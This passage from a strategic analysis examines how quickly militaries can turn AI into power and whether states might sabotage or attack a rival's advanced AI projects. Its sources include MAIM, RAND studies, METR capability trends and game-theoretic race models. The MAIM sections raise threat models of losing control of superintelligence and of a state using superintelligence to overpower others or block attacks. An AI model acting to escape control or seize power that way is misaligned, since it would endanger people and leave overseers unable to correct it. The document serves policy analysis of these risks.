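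Data are harder to observe and may be the tighter limit. Training data from the internet include few secret radar signatures. The Decoder notes that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it would need, including classified images of military platforms and the electronic signatures of radars and weapons. According to SANA, Chinese researchers complain of the same shortage for drones. Its account of the commission's report adds that Russia's experience in Ukraine could help to fill the gap. Analysts could therefore track how much combat data Russia is sharing with China, and how often Chinese ships and aircraft approach American ones to record their signals.

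Computing capacity is easier to count, but the counts are also easier to misread. A March 2026 study from the Modern War Institute at West Point gave the United States a "commanding" lead, citing its more than 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400. Like a count of tanks, this is a poor measure of military power, because data centres differ enormously in size and nearly all of them serve civilian customers. Chips and electricity would be better units. American rules from November 2026 require overseas data centres to identify their end users in countries including China, which should give Washington a better count of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

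Even an exact figure would have to be interpreted carefully, because a country needs far more computing power to develop a leading model than to run a finished one. In its January 2026 notice, the PLA asked for servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen, which are free to download. A chip shortage may delay China's next models for years, but a headquarters could still use the present ones unless it wanted to run thousands of copies at once.

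The most useful figure would be the number of trained units, meaning command staffs that can plan a strike with the system, notice when it is wrong, and continue by hand when the enemy cuts the connection. This would be the equivalent of counting Egypt's combat-ready pilots in 1955. Foreigners can't count such staffs from satellite photographs, but they can track some related signs, such as how long operators stay in their posts, whether schools teach the system to ordinary officers, and whether the people who ran last year's trial are still there. Since January 2026, it has been fair to ask that last question about the PLA at every level. American reformers also have reason to ask it about the Pentagon, where Hegseth has merged several innovation offices into one.

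## Proposals to stop a rival's advanced AI by force or sabotage

Some American strategists think *advanced AI* could shift power so far and so fast that a government falling behind would attack its rival's AI projects. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person.

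The fear depends on an estimate of the integration lag. Under the formula from the German case, a declining state has a reason to fight when its chance of winning will fall steeply within a year or so. A new AI model can cause such a fall only if its owner can turn it into military power that quickly. RAND (2026) treats the race to develop AGI and the race to gain military power from AI as separate contests, and a state could win one and lose the other.

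### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the best-known version of the argument in March 2025 with former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to see a rival's bid for sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their survival. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and overpower other states as the Spanish conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Either way, other states have a reason to wreck the project, and a government that expects this has a reason not to start it.

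They call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to destroying data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument, predicts that MAIM will become the default arrangement between states. To make it stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and keep the United States competitive.

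Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already started from similar premises but concluded that the United States would do better not to race for superintelligence, because the race defeats its own purpose. They argue that a government that races because it thinks superintelligence would be militarily decisive should expect its rivals to think so too, and to act on that belief. Racing therefore invites the attack that the government hoped to prevent by winning.

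Stopping may be hard even if both governments accept that argument. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese choices as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country gains by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse, and so does repeating the game, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The results depend on the payoffs Root assigned, so they show what would follow if governments saw their interests that way.

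### Could anyone carry out the threat?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, restates several objections to MAIM that he and two colleagues have raised. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe.

A government also has no clear point at which to act. A nuclear test is a single event that instruments can detect, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The Soviet cases support him, since American analysts misdated the first Soviet bomb by four years even though they knew what kind of plant and ore it required. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" if each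 government believed that the other might strike at any time.

Their remaining objection is that the threat of attack gives a state a reason to hurry through the last stage and hide how close it is to superintelligence. If it gets there before anyone attacks, it could use the superintelligence to block the attack.

The strength of that objection depends on the integration lag. If an American company finished training a superintelligent model, the country's air defences would be no better the next day. If the model can find and repair the weaknesses in the company's own software within days, hackers may soon be unable to sabotage it. But a missile could still destroy the building until better defences had been designed, built and deployed. Racing past the point of interference is therefore a good plan against hackers but not against missiles.

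A long lag also weakens the reason to attack, because the state that is behind has time to catch up or find countermeasures. MAIM works best if power shifts quickly enough to make preventing the shift worth a war, but slowly enough for rivals to notice and respond. Its supporters have not shown that advanced AI will shift power at that pace.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. If Schram's model of limited strikes, described in the Iranian case, applies to AI, a rival known to be good at sabotage might face a larger AI programme instead of none.

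### When leaders would be tempted to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when a government would choose force. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- what kind of power shift leaders expect
- how well an attack or other preventive step would work
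- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes extreme demands without fighting.

Burdette and Demelash used these variables to examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state that already had AGI was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state without AGI was to attack to prevent one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

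Their variables suggest why. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must attack a leading power over a technology that may not work as feared. A state that already has AGI knows much better what a rival would gain from it, and its AI may make an attack easier. Still, the United States did not attack to keep its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb.

In their framework, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The danger falls if they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces. Clark warns that government advisers who convince a leader that advanced AI will be enormously powerful could also make that leader more willing to attack. To choose an attack, leaders would also have to believe that it would work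 without starting a general war.

A series of exercises at RAND suggests that people's beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively they want to respond to a rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which participants advised a fictional American president. They heard first that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company said it had already reached AGI. Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The participants disagreed as Burdette and Demelash's framework predicts, although people take risks in a game that they might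 not take in office.

Chinese leaders may not hold the beliefs about AI that would lead them to attack. According to Mazarr, most reports say Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely, partly because American security probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore know about American progress without being alarmed by it, until something changed their minds.

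### Ambiguity, nuclear weapons and perception

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers in which political scientists and an AI policy researcher disagree about the source of the danger. RAND published it with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far a rival has got. She proposes shortening that period by developing AI quickly, and openly enough for governments to track each other's test results and computing power. She also hopes that AGI could help leaders foresee how an opponent will interpret their actions. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because companies and countries in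 a hurry neglect safety and security. Ambiguity also does not always lead to war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that leaders may avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how near a threat is.

James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will limit what any state can gain from AGI. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. An attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at once, using thousands of parts that nobody could test together beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares great-power war before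 nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome, and says nuclear weapons turned it into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe.

If Fearon is right, China could fall well behind in AI and still be safe from conquest, which removes much of the reason for a desperate attack. But states might have to make risky changes to keep their nuclear forces safe. Lawfare warns that countries would adopt high-risk strategies if AGI seemed likely to take away their ability to retaliate. Fearon accepts that such efforts could be dangerous, but he doubts that a leader would trust an untested plan enough to launch a disarming strike.

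Karl Mueller of RAND observes that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do, and those expectations could be wrong. A government might attack to stop a weapon that Fearon has good reasons to think impossible. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. The United States would find this advice hard to follow because AI companies shape public expectations far more than the government does, and bold predictions help these companies attract investors.

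Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let the United States win the race to AGI, steal the results and put them to better use. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. He expects nuclear weapons and conventional forces to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He worries more about small or disguised attacks, such as a cyberattack or an assassination, because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible and the attacker may count on that.

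### How fast AI is improving

The best recent evidence comes from a study of internal Anthropic data, reported on 5 November 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI to develop new AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that forecast.

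Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

METR published another measurement on 20 November. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the estimate was about an hour for METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

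Everyday work is messier than these tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that in October the company's agents finished without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks staff gave them that would take a human researcher two to four hours. The best models in METR's tests have roughly that success rate on 27-hour tasks, though the comparison is loose because the models and the work differ. AI is improving quickly by both measures, and OpenAI's figure had doubled since March, but that figure is still closer to what a military headquarters could expect.

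Foreign analysts would have trouble seeing the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had barely changed. The speed-up becomes clear when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. An outsider may therefore misjudge a rival's newest models as well as the rival's ability to use them.

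### Why integration may still take years

If armed forces need five years to integrate an AI model and METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that models can handle will double about 17 times in the meantime, growing roughly 100,000-fold. That forecast is not reliable, but it shows that militaries will have to either integrate AI much faster than they have integrated other technologies or fight with models many generations old.

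Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks that armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Fearon illustrates the delay with a drone swarm. AGI might produce a brilliant design within hours, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of production details and train units to use the drones. They would have different interests and information they did not want to share. Mazarr adds that scientists have to check new discoveries by experiment, which can take years.

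Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents adapt to even a perfect plan, which limits what the first state with AGI could gain in a war and therefore the temptation to attack early.

The slow steps in producing a weapon limit how much time AI can save by speeding up the others. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, of which four go to design, software and planning and six to construction, testing and training. If AI makes design, software and planning ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the weapon would take six years.

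METR's study of Anthropic also offers some support for the slow view. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, yet the company's progress had only about doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but one would expect such a gap if some steps depended on experiments, computing power or agreement between people. Most armed forces would probably gain less than Anthropic, which has no weapons to manufacture and whose staff know AI unusually well. If AI did double the pace of major American weapons programmes, the average time to a first capability would fall from twelve years to six.

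### How AI could shorten the lag

AI can shorten an operation much more when almost all the work happens on computers. Suppose a cyber operation takes 24 months, of which 22 go to finding flaws, writing tools and planning. If AI does that part ten times faster, the total falls to just over four months. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would be better and cheaper than people at almost every economically valuable task done on a computer. If he is roughly right, AI could eliminate most of the 22 months. The 2026 attacks on South Korean banks, mentioned in the previous section, showed that one attacker with a capable model can do serious damage within days.

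Cyber operations also affect the military balance in ways that comparisons of weapons can miss. A state can gain an advantage without integrating AI into its own army if it can use AI to disrupt an enemy's. An army that loses its radars and communications temporarily loses much of the integration it spent years achieving. Even Fearon, who is sceptical of sudden military advantages, says that one side's conventional operations could benefit greatly in the short run if it alone could close every hole in its own networks while disabling the other's command systems. He adds that when both sides have this ability, neither can be sure its own systems will work, which may make them less willing to attack.

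AI might also speed up the slower steps by running realistic training exercises, writing maintenance manuals, predicting which parts will fail and controlling robots in factories. Cheap equipment like Ukraine's drones would probably benefit first, and submarines last.

Several observations would help decide between the two views. If AI is shortening integration, large weapons programmes that began using it in 2025 or 2026 should pass their flight tests and reach trained units early. New planning dates alone would prove little. Analysts could also measure how long a command staff takes to replace one AI model with another and then pass an exercise in which the opponent jams its communications links. If that time fell from years to weeks while aircraft still took a decade, each view would be right about a different part of the armed forces. In cyber operations, the key measure is the time between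 a model's release and its first successful use against a well-defended military network, although governments are likely to keep the most important cases secret.

The evidence so far suggests that militaries can turn new technology into power quickly in cyber operations, but need years to do so in forces that depend on factories and trained crews. A leader who expected superintelligence to transform an entire military within months would be relying on changes that nobody has yet observed outside software.

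### What happens when racers can see each other

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs while its scientists feared that Germany was close behind. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

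In their model, two states compete to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner puts the technology to use, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. State 1 wins with probability

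**1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),**

where the lead is state 1's performance minus state 2's. The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is small, luck matters a great deal, and if m is large, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. The other important quantity is enmity, η, which measures how bad it is to lose to the rival. A successful winner gets 1, the loser gets 1 − η, and both get 0 in a disaster.

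When the two states know that their capabilities are equal, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), or 1 if that is smaller. If η = 1, a race with m = 2 is perfectly safe. Doubling m to 4 cuts safety to 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster. In the table, m = 4, η = 1, and each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the two states know | Chance of disaster |
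|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | 25 per cent |
| That their capabilities are equal | 50 per cent |
| That one is ahead by 0.5 | 39 per cent |
| That one is ahead by 1 | 15 per cent |

States cut back on safety to get ahead when they learn that they are evenly matched, but if they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and still usually wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare races in which both states' capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own, and find that public information is less risky unless the race is highly decisive.

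This qualifies Kreps's case for openness. If American and Chinese models are only months apart, as recent estimates suggest, showing each side how close the other is could lead both to take more risks. A long integration lag lowers η, because losing does less harm if the loser has years to catch up before the winner can use the technology in war. Halving η in the example above, from 1 to 0.5, restores full safety even when the states know they are level. Persuading both governments that the lag is long, if it is, might therefore do more good than telling them who has the better model.

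Emery-Xu and colleagues' model assumes that the two states disagree only about who wins and that neither can attack the other during the race. On such attacks, they cite work by Bas and Coe, which found that a strong state's estimate of how soon its rival will finish arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming.

### Surviving an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend spreading AI development across protected data centres with spare capacity, so that no single strike could stop it.

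The great advantage of protecting data centres is that it does not require anyone to estimate a rival's progress correctly or trust a promise. Mueller also notes that it gives a country little new power to attack, so it should not alarm a rival much.

The main weakness of protection is that it is expensive. A government has to pay in advance to protect all the laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and researchers, because an attacker can choose whichever is least protected. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist measures that slow them down. Dispersal also takes time. If China believed it could sabotage American AI now but not in three years, it would have the same reason to act early that Germany thought it had in 1914. Supporters of MAIM also object to protection, because their form of deterrence works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable.

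Mazarr proposes a broader strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, which combines protection, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a formal American commitment not to attack China's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the commitment to accomplish much alone.

### Promising restraint

A promise not to attack AI projects would leave China uncertain about what the United States would do with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, or change who may authorise their use. It could also give what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees,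 which would make it difficult or impossible to use AI in that way. Some of the strongest guarantees would need technology that doesn't exist yet.

This is another case of the commitment problem, for which Patell and Guest give two reasons. First, AI might bring such large gains that no ordinary penalty for breaking a promise would outweigh them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise if they benefited. Second, leaders change, and may want different things once they hold overwhelming power. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in their reply to critics of MAIM, go further, saying that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

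Patell and Guest answer that an adversary doesn't need complete reassurance, because it would be unsure of several things. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 6 per cent chance of such a threat. If American restraint halved only the last figure, the total would fall to 3 per cent, which might be enough to prevent an attack. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound as long as China starts out doubtful. Patell and Guest concede that the measures they describe would probably not fully reassure Chinese leaders who became convinced that a decisive American advantage was certain and close.

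American companies complicate any such promise because they, not the government, build the models. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. China may therefore not believe that a company is independent of the government, and may judge the government's sincerity by what companies do.

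### Exchanging information

Governments could also share more information about their AI work. Brundage suggests tracking how companies and countries use large amounts of computing power, so that less of it could go to secret projects. Brundage also thinks special hardware could confirm some facts about an AI system without revealing the rest. Such checks could make false alarms less likely and reduce the guesswork that worries Mazarr.

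Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why an agreement would be difficult to enforce. The same AI can serve civilian and military purposes, so a state can easily hide military work behind civilian work. Inspections thorough enough to detect this would also reveal industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets, but a government that expected an advantage from secrecy would have little reason to take part.

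Facts about AI models and computing power would be the easiest to exchange. Exercise results and the number of trained staffs would reveal more about the integration lag, but they would also show an enemy where to attack. Based on the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, exchanging only facts about AI models could make both sides less careful in a close and decisive race.
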